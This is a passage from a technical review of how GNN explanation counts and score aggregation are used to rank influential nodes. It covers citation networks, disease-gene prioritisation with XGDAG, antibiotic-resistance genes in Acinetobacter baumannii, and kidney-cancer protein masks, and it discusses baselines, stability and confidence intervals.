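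Measuring the effect of each deletion directly is slow on large graphs. For ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, it took about 9 hours with a GCN and 41 hours with a more elaborate attention model. Li and colleagues therefore developed an approximation called NORA, which needs one forward run and one gradient calculation for the whole graph. NORA combines estimates of three effects of deleting a node. First, the node's neighbours no longer receive its message, an effect NORA estimates from the gradient and the node's internal numbers. Second, the multipliers at those neighbours change, which NORA estimates from node degrees alone. Third, the altered neighbours pass on altered messages, which NORA handles by repeating the estimate layer by layer.

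NORA has five adjustable constants. Li and colleagues tuned them on the true influence of 10% of the nodes and tested them on the other 90%. They also tested one version without the degree-based part and another with only that part. The table gives each version's correlation with true influence when the model labels nodes. The last column is for P50, a network of 5,435 Twitter users whose political leaning the model predicts.

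| Version | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | ogbn-arxiv, GCN | P50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NORA | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Without the degree-based part | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Degree-based part only | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.625 |

True influence was fairly stable. Li and colleagues averaged it over five training runs and rotated the nodes used for training, because a model treats its training nodes differently. On Cora, influence scores from models with different numbers of hidden units had an average correlation of 0.996 for GCNs and 0.939 for GATs. Between different kinds of GNN, the average was 0.877.

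Influence was also very uneven. On Cora, the top 10% of papers accounted for 45% of total influence and the top 1% for 15%. Even if Arike's top group had contained exactly the 271 most influential papers, about 27 of them would have held a third of the group's influence, and his test can't show whether the count identifies those papers.

Arike keeps the trained model fixed, as do Li and colleagues. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) instead examines how the model itself would change if it were trained without the node. That paper notes that deleting a training node then removes both its edges and its share of the error that training tries to reduce. A paper in the network could have a large effect on a fixed model's output but little effect on training, or the reverse.

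Later work has adopted the fixed-model version. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method for making a trained GNN forget selected data. The method uses NORA's approximation of node influence and derives edge influence from it.

### Does the count add anything to degree?

In Arike's node experiment, every sample removes the same number of nodes but not necessarily the same number of edges. The average paper in Cora has four edges. If papers in the top group averaged twelve edges and papers in the bottom group averaged one, removing 135 papers would remove up to 1,620 edges from the top group and up to 135 from the bottom. In the edge experiment, every sample removes about 271 edges, and the trend reverses. Arike plots average degree for his groups of edges but not for his groups of nodes, and he doesn't compare the frequency ranking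 with a ranking by degree.

The node results support the claim that frequently counted nodes tend to be influential, whatever the reason. To show that explanations reveal something about the model that the graph alone doesn't, the count would have to identify influential nodes better than degree does, and the experiment leaves open whether it does.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that simple facts about the graph would be a hard baseline to beat. The degree-based part of NORA uses no text, gradients or anything else the model has learned, apart from the tuning of its constants, yet its correlation with true influence is 0.869 for the GCN on Cora. One version starts from 1/√(d−1) − 1/√d for each neighbour of the deleted node, where d is the neighbour's degree. This is 0.29 for a neighbour with two edges and 0.0005 for one with 100, so a node scores highly if it has many neighbours with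 few other links. On P50 the correlation falls to 0.625, so graph structure is not always enough to predict influence well.

Frequency counts may well reflect the same structure, since well-connected papers have more chances to appear in explanations. Explanation scores can also correlate with degree. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between Integrated Gradients scores and degree. Arike found similar trends with the two explainers and took this as a sign that they reliably capture similar aspects of stability. But two unrelated explainers would also agree if both counts mostly reflected how many receptive fields contain each paper. That would also explain why the cut-off hardly affected the node results even though it changed the explanations substantially.

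Part of the trend in the DBLP graph would appear with any explainer. An author with no coauthors in the graph appears only in their own explanation, so their count is always 1, and deleting them can't change any other prediction. This puts them at the bottom of both rankings. The graph has 4,057 authors and only 3,528 edges, so it must have at least 529 separate pieces and may include many such authors.

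Arike also tried a topology adaptive GCN (TAGCN), in which a setting K determines how many steps each layer reaches, but these runs failed because the explanations included too many nodes. With K set to 3, one explanation contained hundreds. The problem occurred with both explainers and grew with K, and at K = 1 the model is equivalent to the GCN he had already tested. He attributes the problem to the larger neighbourhood each layer draws on, and suggests trying other explainers. If every explanation contains most of the receptive field, a node's count is close to the number of receptive fields it belongs to, which depends on the graph and the number of steps but not on what the model has learned.

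A fairer test would compare frequently and rarely counted papers of the same degree, and check whether their neighbours also have similar degrees. Computing the true influence of every paper in a graph as small as Cora takes less than a minute, so the test could use individual papers instead of groups.

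## Disease genes: ranking candidates by the number of explanations they appear in

Arike used the number of explanations a node appears in to find nodes whose removal would change a model's outputs. *XGDAG* (Mastropietro, De Carlo and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) uses a similar count to find genes that may be involved in a disease. Laboratory tests of candidate genes are slow and expensive, so researchers want to test the most promising ones first, and XGDAG ranks them directly by the count. Its conclusion is therefore about biology as well as a model, and the main evidence for it comes from databases of disease genes, not from removing nodes.

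### The network and its provisional labels

XGDAG uses a network from BioGRID, a database of protein interactions. Each node is a human gene, and an edge joins two genes whose proteins interact. The largest connected piece has 19,761 genes and 678,932 edges, so each gene has about 69 edges on average.

Mastropietro and colleagues studied ten conditions: breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, liver cirrhosis, drug-induced liver disease, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depressive disorder, intellectual disability and chronic alcoholic intoxication. They took the known disease genes from the curated part of DisGeNET, a database of gene-disease associations. The number of known genes ranged from 255 for alcoholic intoxication to 1,025 for breast cancer.

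A gene without a recorded association may still be involved in the disease. A model trained to treat all such genes as negatives would learn to reject the ones it is supposed to find. An earlier method, NIAPU, therefore sorts the unlabelled genes into four provisional classes: likely positive, weakly negative, likely negative and reliably negative. It computes four features that describe each gene's position relative to the known disease genes, links genes with similar features, and spreads label probabilities along those links.

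A GraphSAGE GNN then learns to predict five classes, which are the four provisional ones and the known disease genes. Each layer combines a gene's own data with the average of its neighbours' data. No two genes in the network are more than seven steps apart, so the model has seven layers to make every gene's receptive field cover the whole network.

The model put 86% of held-out genes in the right class, but this mostly shows that it can reproduce NIAPU's labels from the features NIAPU used to assign them. The features also reveal which genes are already known. *Toward Explainable Biomedical Deep Learning* (Mastropietro, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, defines one feature, NetRing, so that known disease genes score at most 1 and all other genes at least 1. The model's high accuracy on known genes is therefore little evidence that it can recognise new ones.

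### Sorting by M, then by S

The ranking has four steps.

1. Run an explainer on the prediction for each known disease gene.
2. Remove from each explanation every gene that the model does not classify as likely positive.
3. For each remaining gene, record M, the number of explanations that contain it, and S, the sum of its scores in those explanations.
4. Sort the genes by M, and use S only to break ties.

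Suppose an explainer gives two candidates, G and H, the following scores when it explains the known disease genes K1 and K2.

| Candidate | Score for K1 | Score for K2 | M | S | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| H | 0.95 | not included | 1 | 0.95 | 2 |

G ranks first because it appears in two explanations, both with low scores, although H's total score is almost nine times as high. If the explainer dropped scores below 0.055, G would lose its second appearance. The two genes would then tie on M, and H would rank above G on S.

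In the master's thesis *Explainable GNNs in Biomedicine*, which retested the method, Perez Zambrano (2025) reports that XGDAG's explanations cover only the immediate neighbours of the explained gene. If so, a candidate's M cannot exceed the number of known disease genes it is linked to, even though the model uses the whole network. M falls below that number only when the explainer leaves the candidate out of some of those genes' explanations.

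### Why a high count might mark a disease gene

Mastropietro and colleagues justify the count with a principle called connectivity significance, which they take from DIAMOnD, an earlier gene-finding method. The principle is that a known disease gene is likely to be connected to other disease genes. They infer that a candidate that appears in many explanations is more likely to be associated with the disease.

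This claim is different from saying that a candidate influences the model. An explanation of K1 identifies the neighbours that led the model to classify K1 as a disease gene. Concluding that those neighbours are also disease genes requires the biological premise, which could hold even if each neighbour had little influence. GraphSAGE averages over neighbours, so one neighbour among 400 contributes only 1/400 of the average. A candidate linked to two known genes with 400 neighbours each could have an M of 2 and barely affect either prediction, while a candidate that contributes half the average for a known gene with two neighbours might have an M of only 1.

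The number of disease neighbours should also be compared with the number expected by chance. About 5% of the genes in the network are known breast cancer genes. If links were random, a gene with ten links would have about 0.5 disease neighbours, and a gene with 1,000 links would have about 52. Five disease neighbours would be far more than expected for the first gene, while 40 would be fewer than expected for the second. But the second could easily have the higher M, because XGDAG does not adjust M for the number of links.

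Perez Zambrano tested influence more directly, using a simpler two-class version of the model on three of the diseases. Removing what GNNExplainer had marked as important changed the predicted class in 40% of cases, compared with 42% when the importance scores were random. Keeping only the marked parts changed the class in 19% of cases, compared with 40% for random scores. GNNExplainer was better than chance at finding information that was enough for the prediction, but not at finding information the model needed. This would be expected if many genes can substitute for one another.

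### How much of the gain comes from the count?

Mastropietro and colleagues checked the rankings against a larger DisGeNET set, which adds associations from other sources to the curated ones. A candidate counted as correct if it was in the larger set but not among the training genes. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed genes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct genes that are listed).

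XGDAG, DIAMOnD, NIAPU and several other network methods performed similarly on short gene lists, though DIAMOnD was sometimes more accurate. On longer lists, of up to 3,000 genes, XGDAG did best. Its two strongest versions used GNNExplainer and GraphSVX, an explainer that estimates Shapley values for nodes. The scores were still modest, with F1 in the thesis's plots staying below 0.4 for breast and colorectal cancer and below 0.2 for depressive disorder.

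XGDAG also had higher F1 scores than the same explainers used without the provisional labels. Both approaches ranked genes by M and then S, so the comparison does not show whether ranking by the count helps. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the models differed. XGDAG's model learned NIAPU's classes, while the other learned only to separate known disease genes from the rest. The gain could come from better training, from the removal of unlikely candidates, or from both.

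NIAPU's labels do contain useful information. In a test on breast cancer, researchers hid a fifth of the known genes at a time and ran NIAPU on the rest. About 46% of the hidden genes were placed in the likely positive class and only 9% in the reliably negative class, which held 20% of the genes. But if the GNN reproduces these labels, the filter keeps more than half of the hidden genes out of the ranking, however many explanations contain them.

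The comparison with NIAPU's own ranking is the best evidence that XGDAG's later steps add something. Both methods use the same provisional labels, but XGDAG did better on longer lists. The count might explain the improvement, but so might the scores or the number of links to known disease genes. The main article does not compare the (M, S) ranking with a ranking by S alone or by degree. Both rankings would be easy to compute, since XGDAG already records S and the network supplies the degrees.

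Perez Zambrano's replication comes closer to testing S alone. It ranked genes by their summed scores, considered the whole network instead of immediate neighbours, and used no likely positive filter. Its smaller network had 13,328 genes and 138,334 links. For breast cancer, 61% of the genes in the top tenth of the GNNExplainer ranking were correct, compared with 39% for random scores. The summed scores were therefore informative without the count, though the replication did not include an (M, S) ranking for comparison.

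Perez Zambrano nevertheless calls the random explainer "competitive" and concludes that the graph matters more than the choice of explainer. This is fair only for long lists. About 38% of the ranked genes counted as correct for breast cancer, so a list of every gene had an F1 of 0.52. GNNExplainer's top tenth scored only 0.22, because it was too short to contain most of the correct genes. A laboratory that can test 50 genes needs high precision at the top of the list, and a good F1 score for thousands of genes is weak evidence of that.

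### Well-studied genes can gain on both sides

The databases record the interactions researchers have found, which depend partly on which proteins they have tested. Suppose genes A and B each interact with 2% of all proteins, but researchers have tested A against 5,000 proteins and B against 500. The database would list about 100 links for A and 10 for B. If 5% of their interaction partners come from known disease genes, A would have about five disease neighbours in the database and B would have 0.5 on average. A therefore has more chances to appear in explanations, even though both genes interact with the same share of proteins.

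Gene A may also have more recorded disease associations, because more papers examine it. The larger DisGeNET set draws partly on associations that software extracts from published text. If one of these associations links gene A to the disease, the evaluation counts gene A as a correct prediction. The same research attention can thus raise a gene's rank and make it more likely to count as correct, and a high F1 score cannot rule this out.

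Mastropietro warns about this problem in the recorded associations, citing a systematic review which found that 87.7% of all genes could be associated with cancer. XGDAG's candidates may still be right, since a gene may be heavily studied because it matters. But a fair test would compare them with other genes that have similar numbers of links and publications. Another option is to rank genes using an old version of the databases and check the results against later experiments that tested high- and low-ranked genes equally often.

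Mastropietro and colleagues tried cleaner training data for breast cancer, colorectal cancer and liver cirrhosis. They used a network of experimentally validated physical interactions and a smaller, better curated set of disease genes. XGDAG's F1 scores rose, while DIAMOnD's performance fell. This suggests that XGDAG's success doesn't depend entirely on the noisier data. However, the larger DisGeNET set still determined which candidates counted as correct, so any bias in that set remained.

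The cleaner data also make the count less important. Perez Zambrano's data, which seem to come from the same source, include only 24 to 42 known genes per disease. With 24 explanations, M can take at most 24 values above zero, so many candidates are likely to tie and S determines more of the order. XGDAG's better results on the cleaner data therefore give little support for sorting by M first.

### Enrichment results and later use

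Mastropietro and colleagues also ran an enrichment analysis on the top 200 candidates for each disease, as ranked by the version with GNNExplainer. This analysis tests whether a list contains more genes from a known process, pathway or disease than chance would predict. For breast cancer, the significant processes included protein modification and the regulation of DNA transcription and of apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. The leading result for schizophrenia was an androgen receptor signalling pathway, and for intellectual disability it was Au-Kline syndrome, a developmental disorder.

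They found published work connecting each leading result to the disease, but some of the results are very general. Regulation of apoptosis ranked first for liver cirrhosis, and negative regulation of apoptosis ranked first for both prostate cancer and depressive disorder. Processes like these involve many genes and are linked to many illnesses, so a literature search is likely to find some connection. A control list of 200 equally well-connected genes, or 200 random genes from the likely positive class, would make the analysis more convincing. Without one, the results could reflect the filter or how much researchers have studied these genes.

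Little independent evidence shows how the method performs on new diseases. Kubica, Demidov and colleagues (*GRAIL*, 2025) tried to use XGDAG at a Warsaw hackathon in May 2025 to rank genes for hereditary ataxia, a group of disorders that affect coordination. The supplied software set-up did not work, so they built their own and ran XGDAG on its default data. They then found that another tool had to prepare several input files, and ran out of time before analysing the ataxia genes.

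Mastropietro's *Toward Explainable Biomedical Deep Learning*, a 2026 summary of the doctoral work, presents XGDAG as one stage of a pipeline from gene discovery to drug design. Its case study looked for existing drugs that might treat primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune liver disease. The study took its target genes from NIAPU and did not use XGDAG's explanation count to choose them.

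## Antibiotic resistance: how stable a frequency ranking is

Before a laboratory spends money on the top-ranked genes, it needs to know whether retraining the model would put the same genes on top. Shaik and Sarmadi (2026), in *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, trained a GNN to predict whether *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes dangerous hospital infections, resists carbapenems, a family of last-line antibiotics. They ranked the bacterium's genes using GNNExplainer, then tested how much such a ranking changed across five separately trained models.

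### From 2,448 genomes to 50 genes

The dataset has 1,815 susceptible genomes and 633 resistant ones. Each node in a genome's graph stands for a gene product, such as a particular enzyme, and edges join products whose genes are next to each other. Genes with the same product share a node, which is why the average graph has about 3,823 edges but only 1,720 nodes. Product names come from a common vocabulary, so a node means roughly the same thing in every genome. Shaik and Sarmadi call these nodes genes.

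Shaik and Sarmadi used a two-layer GCN that averages the nodes' final numbers and turns the result into one resistance score. It labelled 89.6% of held-out genomes correctly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 93.3% using only a list of the products in each genome. They kept the GCN mainly to generate hypotheses about how resistance works.

They ran GNNExplainer on resistant genomes that the GCN had classified correctly and kept the 20 highest-scoring genes in each. They then pooled the genes' frequency counts and scores into one ranking and took the top 50. They do not give a formula for combining counts with scores.

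Shaik and Sarmadi set the limit of 20 to capture the strongest signal in each genome and stop large graphs from dominating. They wanted a final list long enough to look for shared pathways but short enough to interpret by hand. These practical reasons are sensible, but they don't establish how many genes the model needs for a prediction.

The choice of k, the number of genes kept per explanation, can change which gene comes first. Suppose three genes have the following ranks in ten explanations.

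| Gene | Ranks in the ten explanations | Count, k = 10 | Count, k = 20 | Count, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3rd in four, below 100th in six | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 18th in seven, 40th in three | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 24th in all ten | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each gene ranks first at one of the three cut-offs. A is very important in a few genomes, while C is moderately important in all of them, and no single k shows both. Shaik and Sarmadi report rankings only for k = 20. A gene's count also depends on how many genomes carry it, and text classifiers have the same problem with common and rare words.

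### Five models, 19 genes in common

For the stability test, Shaik and Sarmadi chose ten resistant genomes that all five models had classified correctly. They explained each genome with each model, which made 50 explanations, and built a top 50 for every model. They compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

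Any two of the five lists shared 24.2 genes on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.32, where 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common. Nineteen genes were in all five lists, 24 were in at least four, and 28 were in at least three.

These figures also determine how many genes were in only one list. Across the ten pairs of lists, the shared genes add up to 242. A gene in all five lists adds ten to that total, one in exactly four lists adds six, and one in exactly three lists adds three. Together these genes account for 190 + 30 + 12 = 232. A gene in exactly two lists adds one, so ten genes must have been in exactly two lists. The five lists have 250 places, and genes in two or more lists fill 147 of them. The other 103 places belong to genes that were in only one list, which is about 21 of the 50 genes in an average list.

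Two random lists of 50 genes from 1,720 would share about 1.5 genes (50 × 50 / 1,720), so the real lists agree far more than chance would predict. However, this baseline is easy to beat because many genes may have had no realistic chance of selection. If every list were a random draw from the same 100 plausible genes, two lists would share 25 on average, close to the actual figure, but only about three genes would appear in all five lists. Shaik and Sarmadi found 19, which is good evidence of a repeatable core.

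The rest of the list is much less certain. Ten explanations of 20 genes each contain 200 genes in total, counting repeats, so the 50 listed genes can average at most four appearances each. Some of the lowest-ranked genes may have appeared only once or twice. Even if the explainer picked 20 genes at random from each genome, about ten genes would appear at least twice.

Raw Jaccard values are hard to compare between projects, because chance agreement depends on the length of the lists and the number of candidates. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives a correction called the consistency index,

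(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the number of candidates, k is the length of each list and r is the number of shared items. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical lists. With d = 1,720, the resistance lists score about 0.47. *BIMS-GA*, which describes a method for choosing pancreatic cancer genes, reports 0.88 for lists of 20 genes from 300 candidates.

### Three reasons why lists change

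A list can change because the trained model, the explainer's random starting values, or the explained genomes differ. Shaik and Sarmadi tested the first two causes together and excluded the third by explaining the same ten genomes for all five models.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov faced the same ambiguity when feature scores changed with the random seed. They concluded that the retrained model might have relied on different features, that GNNExplainer might have converged to a different mask, or both. Rerunning the explainer on an unchanged model would separate the two causes.

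Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, ran that test on six collections of graphs. They explained the same model several times and compared the top ten edges. GNNExplainer's Jaccard overlap between runs ranged from 0.18 to 0.80, depending on the data. Switching to a different GNN architecture lowered the overlap by no more than 0.07 on any collection, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the explainer. RCExplainer, which looks for edges that remain important when the graph changes, had an overlap of 0.70 to 0.97 between runs on the same model, but only 0.26 to 0.85 between architectures.

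Which source matters more therefore depends on the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a similar test on models of student performance. The test used counterfactual explanations, which look for input changes that would alter the prediction. Feature scores varied widely when the model's seed changed, and much less when the explainer's seed changed.

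Explaining more genomes reduces only the instability that comes from GNNExplainer's random start. If the random start gives a gene a 60% chance of selection in each genome, independently of the other genomes, its selection rate over 600 genomes will almost certainly be close to 60%. But if a retrained model doesn't use the gene, the rate may fall towards zero however many genomes are explained. The ten-genome test could therefore understate the stability of the main ranking if that ranking used many more genomes. Repeating the test with one fixed model would show how much of the instability more explanations could remove.

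Some variation from retraining may be unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when equally good models can rank correlated, interchangeable features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. Bacteria often inherit resistance genes together, so one trained model may rely on a gene and the next on another inherited with it. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable, but it does so by giving such genes nearly equal scores.

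The choice of instances can change the ranking even more than retraining does. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) rank the input features that a GNN uses for each class, averaging scores over ten example nodes. In one test, they trained five models and used a fixed rule to choose the ten nodes. In another, they kept one model and drew the ten nodes at random five times. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap of the top 20 features.

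| Graph | Five models, fixed rule for choosing nodes | One model, five random draws of ten nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.902 | 0.192 |
| CiteSeer | 0.292 | 0.116 |
| Wisconsin | 0.435 | 0.431 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test used a simpler attribution method and the five models in the first also had different training data. Still, on Cora the same model gave mostly different lists when the ten nodes changed. Sahoo and Mishra avoid this with a fixed rule that always picks the same nodes for a given model. The list is then reproducible, but it still depends on which ten nodes the rule picks. Likewise, we can't tell from Shaik and Sarmadi's average of 24.2 shared genes what ten other genomes would have given.

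### Stable lists can still be wrong

Agreement between runs doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. A program that always returned the first 50 genes in alphabetical order would have a Jaccard overlap of 1. Sahoo and Mishra found a real example on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in five classes. With one architecture, all five models had the same top 20 features, but when the models received only those features, their accuracy was 0.200, no better than guessing. With another architecture, random features gave an accuracy of 0.202.

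Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, ranked genes by their contribution to predictions of tissue type. Averaging over several models made the top 100 genes much more repeatable, but for convolutional networks the new top 100 had no genes in common with the lists from before averaging. Repeatability alone can't show which list better describes what the models use.

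A removal test provides more direct evidence. In *KG-bench*, Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026) used GNNExplainer on a model that predicts which drugs treat which diseases. Removing the top 20% of nodes around a drug and disease lowered prediction performance by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.051 for random nodes. Shaik and Sarmadi report no such test. They could delete the 19 consensus genes from each genome and compare the change in the resistance score with the change after deleting 19 other genes with similar numbers of edges.

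### Resistant and susceptible genomes

Shaik and Sarmadi also explained ten susceptible genomes with each of the five models. For every model, the top 50 genes for susceptible genomes included none of the top 50 for resistant genomes.

If GNNExplainer just picked the best-connected genes in any genome, the two lists should overlap heavily, because the two groups share many genes. Their limited overlap is evidence against that explanation of the ranking, but it is less informative about whether the model has learned two distinct biological patterns.

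If the model simply added up one contribution from each gene, a gene that raises the resistance score would support the prediction in a resistant genome and count against it in a susceptible one. If GNNExplainer favours nodes that support the predicted label, as it tends to do with edges, that gene could enter the list for resistant genomes but not the list for susceptible ones. The lists would then be separate even if the contributions were random numbers. The real model is more complicated, but training it on shuffled labels would show whether separate lists appear anyway.

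### Agreement with the random forest

The GNNExplainer ranking and the random forest's ranking shared 11 of their top 50 genes. By chance, they would share no more than about 1.5, so the two models probably picked up some of the same signal. But both learned from the same genomes and could share mistakes. For instance, if resistant samples came mostly from a few related strains, both models could rely on genes that mark those strains without causing resistance.

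The 39 genes that differ are also hard to interpret. In the stability test, just retraining the GCN replaced about 26 of 50 genes, so much of the disagreement may have little to do with the graph. The two methods also measure importance differently. DnaA, a protein that starts DNA replication, is one of Shaik and Sarmadi's leading candidates and is present in practically all bacteria. A random forest that only receives the presence or absence of each product can't use a product that every genome has. GNNExplainer could still select DnaA if it raised the resistance score in every genome, even if it didn't help separate resistant genomes from susceptible ones.

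Shaik and Sarmadi propose that resistance has three layers: known resistance mechanisms, changes to the cell surface, and metabolism and regulation. These account for 13, 13 and 19 of the GNNExplainer genes and for 16, 10 and 22 of the random forest genes. The proportions are similar, although most of the genes differ. That could mean both models found the same layers, or that almost any 50 genes would divide roughly this way. Sorting several random lists of 50 genes into the same categories would help distinguish these explanations.

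The laboratory candidates come from the original ranking, and Shaik and Sarmadi treat the five-model consensus as a separate check. They caution against reading individual ranks as biomarkers. Because so many genes appeared on only one list, it would be safer to choose candidates from the 19 genes that appeared on all five.

### Putting an interval on a selection rate

Jaccard overlap describes a whole list, but a laboratory may want to know how certain one gene's selection rate is. Wei and colleagues use the bootstrap for a similar purpose. They draw a new sample of the same size from their explained drug-disease pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average importance of each type of node. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. For broad categories of disease, the average importance was 0.621, with an interval of 0.618 to 0.624.

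The same method works for a gene that GNNExplainer selects in six of ten genomes. In each round, we draw ten numbers with replacement from six ones and four zeros and take their average. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the averages run from 0.3 to 0.9.

The bootstrap fails if the gene is in all ten explanations, because every new sample then also consists of ten ones. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, avoids this problem:

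(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the selection rate, n is the number of genomes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Explanations with the gene | Selection rate | Bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 0.72 to 1.0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.69 |

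With ten genomes, the intervals for rates of 0.3 and 0.6 overlap considerably, so the order of two genes with those rates is uncertain. Both methods also assume that the genomes are independent and representative. Shaik and Sarmadi used ten genomes that all five models got right, which probably favours clear-cut cases. If several came from the same outbreak, the ten would also provide less information than ten unrelated genomes, and resampling whole groups of related genomes would be better.

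Neither interval accounts for variation from retraining. Suppose three of the five models select a gene in all ten genomes and the other two never select it. The gene is then in 30 of 50 explanations, and treating these as independent gives a Wilson interval of 0.46 to 0.72. But each model gives the same result for every genome, so the only variation is between models. The relevant sample is therefore the five models, three of which select the gene, and the Wilson interval is 0.23 to 0.88. When results vary across both models and genomes, a bootstrap can resample the models first and then the genomes, although five models are too few for a precise answer.

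## Kidney cancer: averages, medians and a single shared mask

A selection rate counts how often a gene passes the cut-off across explanations, but it discards the gene's scores. Researchers can instead keep the scores and combine them into a sum, a mean or a median. This choice can change which gene ranks first, even with the same model and explanations.

### Five rules, five winners

The table shows the scores of five nodes in five explanations. A dash means the node was outside the receptive field. The count includes scores of at least 0.1, and the mean, median and mean absolute value exclude the dashes.

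| Node | Scores | Count | Sum | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, –, – | 3 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

A has the highest count, B the highest sum, C the highest mean, D the highest median and E the highest mean absolute value. C has a higher mean than B only because it had fewer chances to appear. If the dashes were zeros, C's mean would fall to 0.28. When every node can appear in every explanation, the sum and the mean always give the same ranking. B's median is zero because B matters in fewer than half of the explanations, however high its other scores are.

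E's positive and negative scores cancel, so its sum is the same as for a node the model never uses. This can easily happen in medical data. If high activity of a gene points towards cancer and low activity points away from it, Integrated Gradients may give the gene positive scores in some patients and negative scores in others. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* ranks genes by mean absolute attribution, which avoids this cancellation but also stops random errors from cancelling. A node whose scores were randomly 0.3 or −0.3 would have a mean absolute value of 0.3 and outrank both A and D.

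GNNExplainer's mask values are never negative, so their mean equals their mean absolute value. *DNA Language Model and Interpretable Graph Neural Network Identify Genes and Pathways* (2024) averages such values for each of 138 proteins over 120 people with a disease and 172 without it. A protein that scored 1 in every patient and 0 in everyone else would average 0.41, below one that scored 0.5 in everybody. Ranking rules can also be applied in sequence. Mastropietro and colleagues sort genes by count and break ties by sum.

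### One mask for all patients

Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger designed GNN-SubNet to find groups of interacting proteins involved in a disease. It fits a single mask to many patients instead of explaining each patient and combining the results. Pfeifer, Chereda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ensemble-GNN* that every patient has the same protein network, but the data at its nodes differ. For kidney cancer, these data are gene activity and DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. The model learns to distinguish kidney cancer patients from people with other cancers.

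The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each node, and the program multiplies each node's data by that value. For each patient, the loss is

−log P(y) + mean(m) + 0.1 × mean entropy(m),

where P(y) is the probability that the model gives to the patient's label after masking. As in GNNExplainer, the last two terms favour small masks with values near 0 or 1. The program adds up the losses for a random sample of patients and adjusts the mask to reduce the total. Every 50 rounds it draws a new sample, so a fit of 300 rounds uses six samples. It then converts the mask into edge weights, splits the network into closely connected groups and reports the highest-ranked group.

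In *Modified GNN-SubNet*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Milchi (2024) compared the shared mask with two alternatives. Both fit a separate mask to each patient, then take either the mean or the median of each node's values across patients. Milchi found that the loss fell steadily for the separate masks but not for the shared one, probably because of the changing samples. The recorded losses were negative, which the formula can't produce, so the software may compute something slightly different.

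The three methods can disagree even if every fit works perfectly. In a network of 200 genes, giving one gene full weight adds 1/200, or 0.005, to each patient's loss. Suppose the gene reduces the first term by 0.1 in 30% of patients and makes no difference in the others. Its average benefit is 0.03, which is more than 0.005, so a shared mask would keep it at a value near 1. Separate masks would keep it for only 30% of patients, which gives a mean of about 0.3 and a median of about 0.

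### Fidelity and sparsity

Milchi used a version of the kidney data with 200 proteins and ran each method ten times, training a new model each time. One of the main measures was RDT-fidelity, which tests whether a prediction survives noise in the parts that the mask marks as unimportant. For node data X, mask M and random noise Z, the altered input is

Y = X × M + Z × (1 − M).

A gene with a mask value of 0.8 therefore keeps 80% of its original value and receives 20% noise. Milchi made ten noisy versions of each patient's data and recorded how often the model's prediction stayed the same.

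Sparsity measures how concentrated the mask is. If p is the mask after rescaling its n values to add up to 1, then

sparsity = 1 − H(p) / log n, with H(p) = −Σ p log p.

Sparsity is 0 when all genes have equal weight and 1 when a single gene has all of it.

| Method | Model accuracy | RDT-fidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mask | 75.0% | 0.856 | 0.043 |
| Mean of separate masks | 75.75% | 0.861 | 0.019 |
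| Median of separate masks | 73.0% | 0.837 | 0.039 |

None of the masks narrows the list of genes much. With 200 genes, a sparsity of 0.043 is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 160 of them, and 0.019 to spreading it over about 181. Averaging tends to make masks denser. If half the separate masks select one set of genes and half select another, their mean includes both sets.

The fidelity scores are hard to interpret by themselves, because a mask that keeps every gene at full weight adds no noise and scores a perfect 1, and so does any mask if the model gives every patient the same label. Janczak (2024), in *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*, ran training ten times on these data with the type of model that GNN-SubNet uses, and the model occasionally learned to give every patient the same label.

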